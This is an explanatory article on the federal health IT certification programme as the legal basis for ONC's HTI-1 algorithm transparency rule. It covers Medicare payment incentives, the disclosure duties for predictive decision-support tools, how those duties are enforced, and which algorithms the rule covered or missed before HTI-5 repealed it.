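# Health IT certification as the legal basis for the HTI-1 algorithm transparency rule

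## What is federal health IT certification, and why do developers seek it if it is voluntary?

The US government runs a certification programme for the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient records. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the programme, added a condition that developers make certain facts about the predictive algorithms in their products available to users, including facts about training data and testing. ONC repealed that condition in October 2026, effective 28 December 2026.

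The 2024 rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), is usually called HTI-1, and the repealing rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is usually called HTI-5. ONC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and has no general power over clinical algorithms. It cannot take a bad risk score off the market or order a company to publish facts about one. It can set the requirements a product must meet to be certified, but certification is voluntary, and a company can lawfully sell an electronic health record (EHR) without it.

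Most EHR companies seek certification even though it is voluntary, because their customers have a financial reason to buy certified software. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays many hospitals and clinicians less if they do not use it.

### The statute

Congress created the programme in the HITECH Act of 2009, which also offered hospitals and doctors federal money for putting EHRs to "meaningful use". The government therefore needed a way to decide which software qualified. The Act's certification provision, now at 42 U.S.C. 300jj-11(c)(5), requires the head of ONC to "keep or recognize" one or more programmes for the "voluntary certification of health information technology", in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

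A product earns the certificate by meeting certification criteria. Each criterion is a function or standard, such as electronic prescribing, multi-factor authentication, or the list of a patient's implanted devices. The HHS Secretary adopts the criteria by rulemaking under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, and they appear at 45 CFR 170.315. There were 60 criteria when ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's page on the proposal.

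The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required HHS to add "conditions of certification" for the developer's conduct to the existing criteria for its product. A developer must not obstruct the exchange of health information or stop customers from talking about a product's usability or security. It must publish interfaces through which other software can reach the data, test its product in real settings, and submit attestations and reports to HHS. ONC's regulations call these initial and continuing duties the Conditions and Maintenance of Certification.

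The Cures Act list does not mention algorithms, but ONC tied its disclosure duties to both layers. It wrote a new criterion for "decision support interventions" (DSIs), meaning software functions that support a clinical decision, such as an alert or a risk score. It also added a continuing duty under the Assurances condition. That duty began on 1 January 2025, according to an ONC timeline (2023).

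The transparency rule fits the statute loosely in places. The assurances that Congress described concern information blocking and other conduct that may inhibit the exchange, access and use of electronic health information, and the make-up of an algorithm's training data is not closely related to that. ONC had better support in the broad purposes Congress set for it in 2009, which include reducing medical errors and providing "appropriate information to help guide medical decisions". In the preamble to HTI-1, ONC also cited its duties to promote a more effective marketplace and increased consumer choice, which suit a disclosure rule reasonably well.

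### Who certifies what

Certification applies to a Health IT Module, which may be a whole EHR or a single component of one. ONC's *Criteria Updates Quick Reference* (2025) states that a module has to meet only the criteria for which its developer seeks certification. A company that sells only an electronic prescribing component can therefore certify it without meeting most of the criteria. Any company with at least one certified module is a certified developer and is subject to the conduct duties.

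ONC writes the criteria and oversees the programme. ONC-authorised testing laboratories examine products against the criteria. These laboratories originate in another part of the HITECH Act (42 U.S.C. 17911), which gave NIST a role in a voluntary testing programme. Private organisations called ONC-Authorized Certification Bodies (ONC-ACBs) issue the certificates, maintain each product's entry on a public list and check products after certification. ONC can also investigate a product or developer itself, through a process called direct review.

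How much testing a criterion involves varies a good deal. For the DSI criterion, the ONC reference sets out a light procedure:

1. The developer attests to its ONC-ACB that the product meets the requirements.
2. The ONC-ACB confirms that the attestation is complete and updates the product's public listing.
3. The developer also runs summative usability testing, a trial of the finished design with users, and sends the documentation to its testing laboratory.

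Nobody in that sequence tests the algorithm on patient records to see whether it predicts well. Certification shows that the software has a disclosure function, and buyers have to judge the quality of the predictions themselves.

### From the certificate to Medicare

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), another agency within HHS, runs Medicare. Its Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program covers hospitals, and its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) covers physicians and other clinicians. Both programmes call for the use of certified electronic health record technology (CEHRT).

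CMS's regulatory definition of CEHRT names some criteria directly and takes the rest from the Base EHR definition, a minimum set of certified functions that ONC writes and can amend. The Healthcare Financial Management Association, a professional body for hospital finance staff, reproduces a table showing both routes in *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). In that table, the criterion for recording family health history counts towards CEHRT because CMS names it directly, while the DSI criterion counts because it belongs to the Base EHR.

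ONC can change what Medicare expects of hospitals and clinicians by editing its own Base EHR definition, and it did so in HTI-1. Until the end of 2024, software could meet the definition's decision-support requirement through an older, less demanding criterion, clinical decision support. From 1 January 2025, only the DSI criterion would meet that requirement, according to an ONC (2023) overview. A hospital whose software did not meet the DSI criterion no longer had a Base EHR and therefore no longer had CEHRT, so it could not satisfy the Promoting Interoperability Program.

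A developer that disliked the disclosure duties could have declined to certify to the DSI criterion, kept its other certificates, and faced no fine. Its customers would then have had to find the missing function elsewhere or accept the Medicare penalty. Because CEHRT can combine modules from several companies, a niche vendor could leave the DSI criterion to the hospital's main EHR supplier. The main supplier could skip the criterion without exposing its customers to the penalty only if they were willing to buy and integrate another company's decision-support module.

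CMS can also remove criteria from its own part of the definition without ONC. In the hospital payment rule of 31 July 2026, it dropped four criteria that it had named directly, including family health history, effective 1 January 2027. Some commenters wanted CMS to wait for HTI-5, which ONC had not yet finalised, but HFMA reports that CMS said it did not need to. The DSI criterion was not one of the four. ONC had the authority to change that criterion's content, and did so in HTI-5.

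### What a hospital stands to lose

Each year CMS raises the rates it pays for inpatient stays, using an index of hospital costs called the market basket. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) gives a market basket increase of 3.2%. CMS subtracts 0.9 percentage points for productivity, leaving an update of 2.3%. A hospital receives the full update only if it reports quality data and is a "meaningful user" of EHRs.

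A hospital that is not a meaningful user loses three quarters of the market basket increase, which is the rise CMS expects in the prices hospitals pay. People sometimes describe the loss as three quarters of the annual update, which is smaller because it includes a productivity cut. When the market basket increase is 3.2%, the hospital loses 2.4 percentage points. The full update is 2.3%, so the hospital's rates fall by 0.1%.

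The example below is a hospital with $100 million in affected Medicare payments, whose patients and other payment adjustments stay constant. The update percentages come from HFMA's summary of the rule.

| Hospital's position, fiscal year 2027 | Update | Payments after update |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements | +2.3% | $102.3 million |
| Fails quality reporting only | +1.5% | $101.5 million |
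| Fails meaningful use only | −0.1% | $99.9 million |
| Fails both | −0.9% | $99.1 million |

Failing meaningful use costs this hospital $2.4 million in one year. (Three quarters of the net update would have been about $1.7 million.) To make financial sense for the hospital, an uncertified EHR would have to beat its certified rivals by more than $2.4 million a year in price or value. The hospital needs certified software to get the full update, but it must also report on a set of measures and meet minimum requirements.

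Hospitals submit their data for 2026 by 1 March 2027, and any penalty affects their payments in fiscal year 2028. On the same schedule, current payment rates reflect reporting for 2025, the first year in which CEHRT had to include the DSI criterion.

Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, face a milder penalty. Medicare pays them 101% of their reasonable costs, or 100% if they are not meaningful users. A hospital with $20 million in reasonable costs would lose $200,000. CMS also grants exceptions for significant hardship, for up to five years.

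### What a clinician stands to lose

MIPS raises, lowers or leaves unchanged what Medicare pays clinicians under Part B, which covers doctors' services. The adjustment depends on a score covering quality, cost, improvement activities and promoting interoperability, according to HFMA's *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary Part III* (2026). Only the last category depends on CEHRT. Performance in 2027 will affect payment in 2029, according to AHIMA's fact sheet *CMS Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026).

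A clinician needs 75 points out of 100 to avoid a negative payment adjustment, and CMS has fixed that threshold through the 2028 performance period, according to the reporting vendor MDinteractive. Promoting interoperability normally carries 25 of the 100 points under the Medicare statute. A clinician with no CEHRT and no exemption from the category can therefore score at most 75, and avoids a cut only with perfect scores in everything else. The statute caps the cut at 9%, or $18,000 on $200,000 of Part B payments. Only very low scorers lose that much, and a clinician who scores just under 75 loses far less.

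In its release of 4 November 2026, CMS said that it will end the traditional MIPS reporting option from the 2031 performance period and move clinicians to the MIPS Value Pathways, which are specialty-based sets of measures, or to alternative payment models. The pathways are a different way of reporting within MIPS, so the payment adjustment remains.

### How widely providers use certified products

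At the time of HTI-1, according to ONC, more than 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals had certified EHRs, as did the practices of 78% of office-based physicians. The Medicare penalty mainly targets this group of hospitals.

The 2027 payment figures are also consistent with nearly every hospital having decided to avoid the meaningful use penalty. CMS estimates an average rate increase of 2.2% across all hospitals, compared with 2.3% for hospitals that meet both the meaningful use and quality reporting requirements. HFMA attributes the 0.1-point gap to hospitals that fail one or both. If all of those hospitals had lost 2.4 points for failing meaningful use, they would account for only about 4% of payments. This estimate is loose because some of them failed only quality reporting and because rounding can noticeably distort a gap this small.

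Certification is therefore close to a requirement for a developer that wants hospital customers. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the penalty. Without the penalty, hospitals might well have bought EHRs from the same few large companies, and those companies might have kept their certificates to protect their reputations. But a hospital has no obvious reason of its own to insist on a particular decision-support criterion, and the Base EHR definition gave it a financial reason worth millions of dollars.

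### Where the pressure is weak

The physician figure means that more than a fifth of office-based doctors have not adopted certified software. MIPS applies only to clinicians who bill Medicare Part B, and in recent years CMS has excused small practices from the interoperability category by shifting its weight to the others. The gap is clearest in paediatrics. In the Cures Act, Congress directed HHS to adopt criteria for the voluntary certification of software for children's care, but Medicare covers few children, so a paediatric practice has little Medicare money at stake whichever product it buys.

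The Promoting Interoperability Program also excludes whole classes of institution. It covers eligible hospitals and critical access hospitals, but not nursing homes, psychiatric hospitals or rehabilitation hospitals. Eleven cancer hospitals are exempt by statute from the inpatient payment system, so a cut to its annual update does not affect them. Long-term care hospitals have a separate payment system, in which CMS can take 2 percentage points off the update for missing quality data, but the interoperability programme does not cover them. A company that sells only to providers like these can treat certification as voluntary, as the statute describes it.

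Even within the programmes, the pressure to use certified products is proportional to Medicare revenue. A hospital with $5 million of affected payments risks losing $120,000 a year. A cheaper or better uncertified product might offset that loss.

The last gap is that a company can stay out of the programme without losing Medicare-dependent customers if it makes only a tool such as a sepsis predictor or image-reading software and sells it directly to hospitals. CMS asks hospitals and clinicians to use CEHRT, which means the functions in the Base EHR and a handful of others, but it does not ask them to buy these tools from a certified developer. If the company stays out, ONC has no certificate to withhold from it.

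## What did HTI-1 require of certified developers, and how could ONC enforce it?

HTI-1 required developers certified to the DSI criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), to give their customers a place in the software to read about the algorithms they were using. A developer that supplied a predictive algorithm as part of its product also had to write that information, manage the algorithm's risks, and keep both the information and the risk management up to date. These duties apply until 28 December 2026, when HTI-5 removes them.

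HTI-1 defined a Predictive DSI as a decision-support function whose algorithm derives relationships from training data and outputs a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The product had to let a hospital activate Predictive DSIs and record information about them, but the developer did not have to supply any. ONC also set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, so a developer could report that its score missed half of all cases and still meet the criterion, as long as the report was true and complete.

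Suppose an EHR company supplies a score that estimates an adult patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside hospital tested the score on its own patients in 2021. In June 2025 the company retrains the model and sends the new version to its customers, but the information screen still shows the old version's 2021 results.

### What users could see

ONC's guide to the criterion, *Decision support interventions*, lists 31 facts that the developer had to address for each Predictive DSI it supplied. ONC called these facts source attributes and arranged them in nine groups. The examples below are for the sepsis score.

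| Group | Number | Example | Could the developer mark it "not available"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who funded the score's technical development | No |
| Purpose | 4 | For adults on general wards, to inform a doctor's decision | No |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Do not use on children | No |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data left out; whether race is an input | No |
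| Fairness in development | 2 | How the company tried to reduce bias | No |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the score on another hospital's patients, and how | Yes |
| Measures of performance | 5 | Accuracy in test data; effect on deaths | For 3 of the 5 |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often the company checks accuracy; accuracy at the customer's own hospital | For 2 of the 4 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the company revises the score | Yes |

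The developer could mark 11 of the 31 attributes "not available", including much of what a cautious buyer would most want to know. A company that had never tested its score on outside data, or measured whether it saved lives, could comply by disclosing that it had not. That disclosure is still useful to a hospital choosing between two products, but the rule did not require the company to do either evaluation.

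For alerts that apply published research or guidelines, which ONC called evidence-based DSIs, the list was shorter, with 13 attributes: a citation, the developer, the funding source, the release and revision dates, and whether the alert used any of nine kinds of patient data, such as race, language or date of birth. The longer list for Predictive DSIs had no entry for a release date. A careful description of the outside test would probably have mentioned 2021, but the sepsis company did not have to give the year in a separate field.

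The descriptions had to be complete, up to date and in plain language. The product had to show them to "a limited set of identified users", which a hospital could restrict to, say, its informatics staff. Patients and researchers had no right to see them. The identified users could also edit the entries and add new ones, so a hospital that tested the sepsis score on its own patients could record the result beside the developer's figures.

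### Managing risk

The developer had to analyse each Predictive DSI it supplied for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It then had to mitigate the risks it found and adopt governance policies, including for how it acquired, managed and used data. The criterion sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

The public could see a summary of this work. The rules for certification bodies in *ONC Health IT Certification Program* (eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations) require the developer to submit a link that anyone can open "without any preconditions or additional steps". The link appears in the product's entry on ONC's public list. A researcher could read how the sepsis company said it managed risk, but would need a hospital's cooperation to find out how well the score performed.

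Drummond Group (2024), which tests and certifies health software, published a survey of developers in August 2024, less than five months before the deadline. Of those who responded, 57% called the DSI requirements very or extremely challenging, and 51% expected their projects to take more than five months. Drummond sells services to developers, so it had some interest in the results.

### Keeping the information current

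Certification shows that a product met the criterion on a particular date. The sepsis company could have passed in December 2024 with correct entries, and its failure began only when it retrained the model.

Under the Assurances condition (45 CFR 170.402(b)(4), in eCFR's *§ 170.402 Assurances*), a developer certified to the DSI criterion has a continuing duty to "review and update as necessary" its source attributes, risk management practices and public summary. The rule sets no fixed interval between reviews. The sepsis company breached this duty by leaving the old results in place after the update.

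The case would be harder to decide if the company had kept the old model. Its 2021 results would have been old but accurate, and the text does not expressly require a new test. One could argue that four years of changes in patients and laboratory practice created a risk to validity that the company had to analyse and mitigate. But the company could answer that it had considered the risk and judged it acceptable.

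The other Conditions of Certification cover information blocking, communications, application programming interfaces, real-world testing, attestations, and "Insights" reports on how customers use certified products. Each April and October, a developer attests that it has complied with the conditions that apply to it, including Assurances. It must also keep records proving its compliance, usually for ten years from its first certification.

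### Surveillance by the certification bodies

ONC-ACBs do the routine checking. They certify products under the DSI criterion on the developer's attestation, so they begin with little evidence of their own. After certification, an ONC-ACB must investigate whenever it learns of facts that would make a reasonable person question whether a product still conforms. This is called reactive surveillance. ONC-ACBs may also check products at random, but they are not required to.

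Under its *ONC-ACB 2026 Surveillance Plan* (2026), SLI Compliance, one of these bodies, reviews each certified developer's website at least once a year, and for Predictive DSIs it looks for the public link to the risk management summary. It also collects a list of relevant customer complaints from developers every quarter. The website review would catch a missing link but not the sepsis company's outdated results, which appear only inside the hospitals' software. An investigation would therefore most likely start with a complaint from a user who knows that the model has changed and notices that the results haven't been updated.

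An investigation into some other fault might also uncover the problem. *ONC New*, an SLI Compliance article on HTI-1, reported that ONC had asked certification bodies to pay specific attention to source attributes when a product came under surveillance. The request covered only the older clinical decision support criterion and its evidence-based alerts, not Predictive DSIs. Under its 2026 plan, SLI adds at least one criterion from ONC's priority list to a reactive investigation if the product is certified to any on the list. It chooses based on risk and whether it has checked the criterion in the past two years. An investigation that began with faulty electronic prescribing may or may not reach the DSI disclosures.

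If a hospital complained about the sepsis score, the ONC-ACB could ask for screen captures or a live demonstration. If it found that the product did not conform, it would have to demand a corrective action plan. The company would have to say how many customers the fault might affect, alert them, correct the entries everywhere and attest that it had finished. The ONC-ACB must start suspending the certificate if the company submits no plan within 30 days or no acceptable revision within 90, or as soon as it misses a deadline in an approved plan. If the company still does not act, the ONC-ACB can withdraw the certificate.

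The company could not avoid enforcement by dropping the DSI criterion, because an ONC-ACB may not reduce the scope of a certification while the product is under surveillance or a corrective action plan. The public product list would also show the nonconformity, the date it was found and the progress of the correction.

The same outdated figures also breach the Assurances condition, where the ONC-ACB has a smaller role. SLI passes complaints about compliance with the conditions to ONC, which enforces them itself. Any ONC-ACB that learns of information that might justify a direct review must also send it to ONC within a week.

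### Direct review by ONC

ONC (2016) gave itself the power of direct review in a rule on oversight of the programme, and later extended it to developers' conduct. Under 45 CFR 170.580 it can investigate if it reasonably believes that:

- a certified product may not conform and may be contributing to a serious risk to public health or safety;
- a product may not conform and the case would be difficult for an ONC-ACB, for example because it needs confidential information or involves several certification bodies; or
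- a developer has not complied with a Condition or Maintenance of Certification requirement.

The sepsis company's case fits the last ground easily, but the safety ground is harder to use. ONC says on its direct review page that it focuses on certified capabilities and examines other functions only where they interact with those capabilities and affect their performance. Here, ONC certified only the display of information about the score. If the new model missed septic patients, ONC could readily pursue the misleading disclosure, but it would have more trouble treating the bad predictions themselves as a breach.

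A contested case would run as follows:

1. ONC can begin with a notice of potential non-conformity. The company normally has 30 days to explain itself, and must open its records on the product's development and testing.
2. If ONC confirms the breach, it sends a notice of non-conformity. The company must propose a corrective action plan within 30 days and has 90 days from the notice to produce one that ONC considers adequate.
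3. If the company does not cooperate or does not carry out the plan, ONC can terminate the certificate. For a fault in the product, ONC must first propose termination and give the company 10 days to respond. For a breach of a condition, it can skip that step.
4. The company has 10 days to announce an appeal and another 30 to file it. A hearing officer who took no part in the original decision usually decides on the written record within 30 days. There is no witness testimony, and the regulations allow no further review.

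If the company used all the time allowed and ONC took none, the process would last 190 days. The product stays certified during the appeal, but the company may not market or sell it as certified.

Suspension is faster, because ONC can suspend a certificate at any time if it reasonably believes the product may present a serious risk to public health or safety, and an appeal does not delay it. During a suspension, the developer cannot get any other product certified. For the sepsis score, ONC would need some reason to think the old figures were putting patients in danger, for instance by leading doctors to trust a score that no longer worked.

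Termination also triggers a ban under 45 CFR 170.581 on certifying any of the developer's health IT. The same ban applies if an ONC-ACB withdraws a certificate because the product failed a criterion, or if the developer withdraws its own product from the programme to avoid an investigation. ONC can also impose a ban for a breach of a condition without terminating a certification. To return, the developer must ask ONC in writing, resolve any breach of a condition and show that it has provided appropriate remedies to the affected customers.

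### How credible is the threat?

ONC has few sanctions of moderate severity. The Cures Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for information blocking, but ONC cannot fine a developer for an outdated source attribute. It can demand a correction, which is inexpensive, or end the company's certification, in which case the company could lose most of its hospital customers. The main penalty between these two is the embarrassment of a public corrective action plan.

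The correction might not produce a new outside test. Since nobody has tested the retrained sepsis model at another hospital, the company could delete the 2021 results and truthfully mark external validation "not available". It would still have to report how the new version performed on test data from the same source as its training data. Doctors would no longer mistake the 2021 results for evidence about the new version, but they would have no evidence of how it performs at other hospitals.

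Termination would also expose hospitals that had done nothing wrong to the Medicare payment cut, but the Cures Act requires HHS to exempt any hospital that cannot be a meaningful user because its EHR has lost its certification. The exemption needs annual renewal and has the same five-year limit as CMS's hardship exceptions. Clinicians in the same position can ask CMS to remove the interoperability category from their MIPS score.

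This exemption makes the threat of termination more credible, because ONC can act against a developer without also cutting its customers' Medicare income. It also reduces the harm to the developer, since existing customers have time before they must leave. But the exemption does not pay for a replacement EHR, which can take years to install and cost a large hospital system hundreds of millions of dollars. ONC seems very unlikely to impose that on dozens of hospitals over one outdated validation result. Termination is a more realistic threat to a small vendor, or to one that refuses to cooperate.

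In its *Certification Program Oversight and Enforcement Fact Sheet* (2025), ONC describes its enforcement processes as designed to "encourage and assist developers". According to EHRIntelligence's *How ONC Ensures Certified Health IT Conformance Post Lab-Testing*, ONC and the certification bodies had reviewed and acted on 383 complaints since 2017, a count that predates HTI-1. Revocations were rare in the programme's early years. Fierce Healthcare's *ONC issues surveillance guidance for certification contractors* counted two, both of EHRMagic products that had failed re-testing.

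Neither ONC's direct review page nor its enforcement notices page lists a developer that broke the DSI rules. This does not show that every developer complied, because an ONC-ACB's finding would appear on the product list instead.

### What ONC chose not to enforce

An agency can announce that it will not act on certain breaches for a time, a practice called enforcement discretion. ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025) contains six such announcements, dated March to November 2025, some of which extend into 2026 or beyond. None suspended the duty to provide source attributes, manage risk or keep the information current.

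Four did affect the DSI criterion in smaller ways. After the government shutdown of October and November 2025, ONC gave developers two more months, until 1 March 2026, to make the updates due on 1 January. For the DSI criterion, the required update was a move to a newer version of the national core data set, USCDI. ONC also gave developers until the end of December 2025 to file the attestations of compliance due in October, but this extension did not excuse any breach in the period they covered.

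In June, ONC stopped expecting real-world testing plans for 2026 and dropped the 2025 results reports for every criterion except four that cover programming interfaces. The DSI criterion was therefore no longer subject to this check. But the testing concerned interoperability, and ONC could not have used it to learn whether a sepsis score was accurate.

The March notice is less clear about what developers still had to disclose. ONC said it would not act against a product for being unable to categorise patients by sexual orientation or gender identity under any criterion that refers to the newer data set. The DSI criterion is one of these, and it also requires developers to disclose whether an algorithm uses those two kinds of data. ONC did not mention that disclosure, so a cautious developer would have kept making it.

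### Liability for false statements

A developer that lies about its product faces a larger financial risk outside the certification programme, under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to do so. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. An EHR developer does not usually bill Medicare, but its customers do, and some of their payments depend on using certified software. If the developer obtained its certificate by deception, it may have caused its customers to submit false claims.

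The Department of Justice used this theory against eClinicalWorks, a large EHR vendor, which agreed in May 2017 to pay $155 million without admitting liability. The government alleged that the company had cheated on a test of whether its software could retrieve standard drug codes by typing the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software instead of connecting it to a full database. Doctors then used the product to claim federal incentive payments.

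Practice Fusion's case is closer to the subject of HTI-1 because it involved decision support. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in exchange for using its EHR to influence prescribing. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain treatment, and it let drug companies help decide when their alerts would appear and what information they would show doctors. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million, including about $118.6 million to settle civil claims over the kickbacks and separate allegations that it had misrepresented its software to get it certified. Healthcare Dive had earlier named Practice Fusion among the products that no longer met certification requirements.

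An honest entry in the funding source field could have warned doctors about the pain alert. But a company willing to hide a kickback would probably have lied there too, and neither the developer's attestation nor a yearly check of its website would be likely to expose the lie. Whistleblowers and prosecutors with access to internal emails are more likely to expose it.

The sepsis company's liability depends on what it knew. Forgetting to replace the 2021 results is careless, but the Act requires at least reckless disregard for the truth. The case would be much stronger if managers knew that the figures described the old model and still attested in October that the company had met its conditions. The government would also have to show that the falsehood was material to Medicare's decision to pay. The company could reply that ONC normally asks for a correction and leaves the certificate in place,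 so Medicare would have paid the hospitals the same amount.

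## Which algorithms did the rule reach, and which did it miss?

HTI-1's disclosure duties applied to a predictive decision support intervention (Predictive DSI) only if a certified developer supplied it as part of its Health IT Module. If a hospital ran two sepsis scores that worked the same way, one from its record vendor and one from another company, only the record vendor had to provide source attributes. ONC defined Predictive DSIs very broadly but imposed the duties on a fairly narrow group of suppliers.

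### What counted as a Predictive DSI

The definition depended on how the software had learned, regardless of the risk it posed. In the preamble to HTI-1, ONC gave examples that would probably qualify: models that look for tumours in images, predict sepsis or suicide attempts, pre-select a likely order for the doctor, draft clinical notes, or route patients' messages to the right staff member. Commenters asked ONC to exempt low-risk tools. ONC refused, saying that risk is hard to grade and that administrative tools also affect care.

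The SOFA score, which doctors use to measure organ failure, would probably not qualify as a predictive DSI, because experts wrote its rules and no algorithm learned them from data. It would probably count as an evidence-based DSI, which has the shorter list of attributes. A model that sorts messages would qualify if it had learned from past messages. ONC also left out models trained only on unlabelled data, because there is no known outcome to check their accuracy against. Large language models generally qualified, because they learn by predicting the next word in a text and the text itself contains the right answer.

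Developers decided whether their own products met this definition. ONC did not assess whether a particular algorithm was a Predictive DSI, according to its guide to the criterion. A developer that wrongly classified a tool as rule-based would have shown users a much shorter list of facts about it, and an ONC-ACB would have had little reason to notice.

### From "enables or interfaces with" to "supplied by"

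ONC's original proposal, published in April 2023, went much further. It would have required certified developers to manage the risks of every Predictive DSI that their modules "enable or interface with", and to publish a summary of how they did so. A module enabled a model if the calculation ran inside the module, regardless of who wrote the model. It interfaced with a model if the calculation ran elsewhere and the module launched it or delivered its output to users. Each developer would have attested "yes" or "no" to whether its module did either, and a "yes" would have triggered the extra duties.

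Developers objected that they could not attest to whether their certified records were connected to predictive models. Hospitals can connect outside apps through the records' standard programming interface, and a developer may have no contract with an app's maker or even know that the app is there. If a company had attested "no" and one customer had connected a readmission model six months later, the company might have had to go back to its ONC-ACB, change its answer and take on duties for a model it had never seen. ONC accepted that developers "could not reasonably validate" what their customers had connected, and that even companies with no interest in predictive models would have felt obliged to attest "yes".

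The final rule dropped the attestation and changed "enables or interfaces with" to "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module". "Supplied by" covers models that the developer or its subsidiary wrote, and other companies' models that the developer includes in its product. In ONC's reading, the developer has taken on "stewardship and accountability" for such a model. "As part of its Health IT Module" means that the developer has explicitly offered customers the ability to use the model. Under this wording, a hospital's own choices could no longer create duties for the developer.

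The new wording still left it unclear whether the rule covered other companies' models that hospitals might buy through a record vendor's online marketplace. The vendor would arguably be offering its customers the capability to use the models, which supports coverage, but each hospital would be choosing and buying the model itself. The terms of the contract between the vendor and the model's maker would probably have mattered most.

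The ONC guide also links the phrase "as part of its Health IT Module" to products certified to the DSI criterion. A certified developer that sold a model as a separate, uncertified product could therefore at least argue that the duties did not apply to that model.

### The dispute over ONC's authority

A minority of commenters argued that ONC had no power to adopt any of the proposals. They relied on the Cures Act's list of conditions of certification, which does not mention algorithms, and asked ONC to say which item each proposal fell under. They also objected that the proposals would affect software outside the certification programme.

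ONC replied that its power to adopt certification criteria comes from parts of the statute other than the one its critics cited, and that the Cures Act conditions had added to the programme without limiting it. ONC also pointed to Congress's definition of a "qualified electronic health record", which includes the capacity to provide clinical decision support. The programme had included a decision-support criterion since 2010, and ONC argued that Congress had set no specific limits on that capability and had expected the criteria to change with the technology.

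This is a good answer to the claim that ONC could not regulate decision support at all, but it is less convincing on how much ONC could demand. ONC needed the broad purposes in the 2009 statute to go from regulating a record system's capacity to provide decision support to demanding facts about how someone built a particular algorithm, such as the make-up of its training set. In June 2024, less than six months after HTI-1, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that courts must decide what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's reasonable reading. That would have made the argument riskier for ONC in court.

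The objection about uncertified software became much weaker when ONC adopted the phrase "supplied by". ONC gave mainly practical reasons for the change, but the new wording also made the rule easier to defend, because every remaining duty applied to a company that had chosen to certify a product.

### Five cases

The table shows how the final test applies to five common arrangements, assuming that each tool meets the definition of a Predictive DSI and that the hospital's record system is certified to the DSI criterion.

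| Tool | Did anyone have to disclose source attributes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score built by the record vendor | Yes, the vendor | The vendor wrote it and offers it as part of the certified product |
| Another company's model that the vendor includes in its product | Yes, the vendor | By including the model, the vendor takes responsibility for it |
| Outside model that the hospital buys and connects itself | No | The record vendor did not supply it, even if the result appears in the patient's record |
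| Readmission model built by the hospital | No | The hospital supplied it and is not acting as a certified developer |
| Generative tool from a company with no certified product | No, if the hospital buys it directly | The company has no certificate, and no certified developer has supplied the tool |

Whether the rule covered an algorithm could depend on who supplied it. The rule covered LACE+, a published formula for predicting death or urgent readmission after a patient leaves hospital, if the record vendor built it into the product, but not if the hospital's own analysts programmed it. Similarly, the rule did not cover a tool that drafts notes from a recorded consultation when a start-up sold it directly to a hospital. If the record vendor then put the same tool in its standard product, the vendor had to provide the source attributes.

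Hospitals asked ONC to leave out the models they build themselves, arguing that they understand their own tools better than a vendor's customers understand the products they buy. That is true of the data scientists who build a model, but less so of a nurse who sees its score. ONC similarly noted that clinicians may use in-house tools without knowing how colleagues developed or evaluated them, but it put no duty on the hospital.

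### The empty fields

Certified software had to offer the same editable source attribute fields for tools outside the rule, whether a hospital built those tools or bought them elsewhere. A hospital that connected an outside sepsis model could therefore enter the maker's description of the training data, the hospital's own test results, and a warning not to use the score on children.

ONC wanted hospitals to have the same technical means of documenting a model wherever it came from. It also let record vendors design the fields so that the vendors could not see what other companies entered, which could reassure competitors that did not want to reveal the details of their models to a vendor.

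But nobody had to fill in the fields for a model that the record vendor did not supply. The vendor had no duty to obtain the information, the model's maker held no certificate that could be withdrawn, and the hospital was a customer of the certification programme with no duties under the criterion. A hospital with enough bargaining power could make completed fields a condition of purchase, and a standard federal list made that easier to request. A small hospital buying a popular product would have had less success.

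Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that HTI-5 eliminates the "model cards" for covered tools too. So once the rule takes effect, the fields and the boundary between covered and uncovered tools will no longer serve a federal purpose.

### How large was the gap?

The best evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025) analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals used models from their electronic health record vendor. About half of all hospitals therefore had at least one model from the type of supplier that HTI-1 targeted.

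In the 2024 survey, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals reported using predictive AI, according to the ONC data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Among those hospitals, about 80% used models from their electronic health record vendor, about half used models from a third party, and about half used models they had built themselves. Many used more than one of these sources, and the average was nearly two.

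At least half of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024, and more than a third of all hospitals, had a model from a source other than their record vendor. These shares roughly indicate how many hospitals had a tool outside the rule, because the rule would have covered some third-party models that record vendors had included in their products.

None of these figures measures the share of models or patients that the rule missed. A hospital with twenty models from its record vendor and one of its own counts once in each category. A single sepsis score may run on every inpatient, while a specialist model might be used for ten patients a week.

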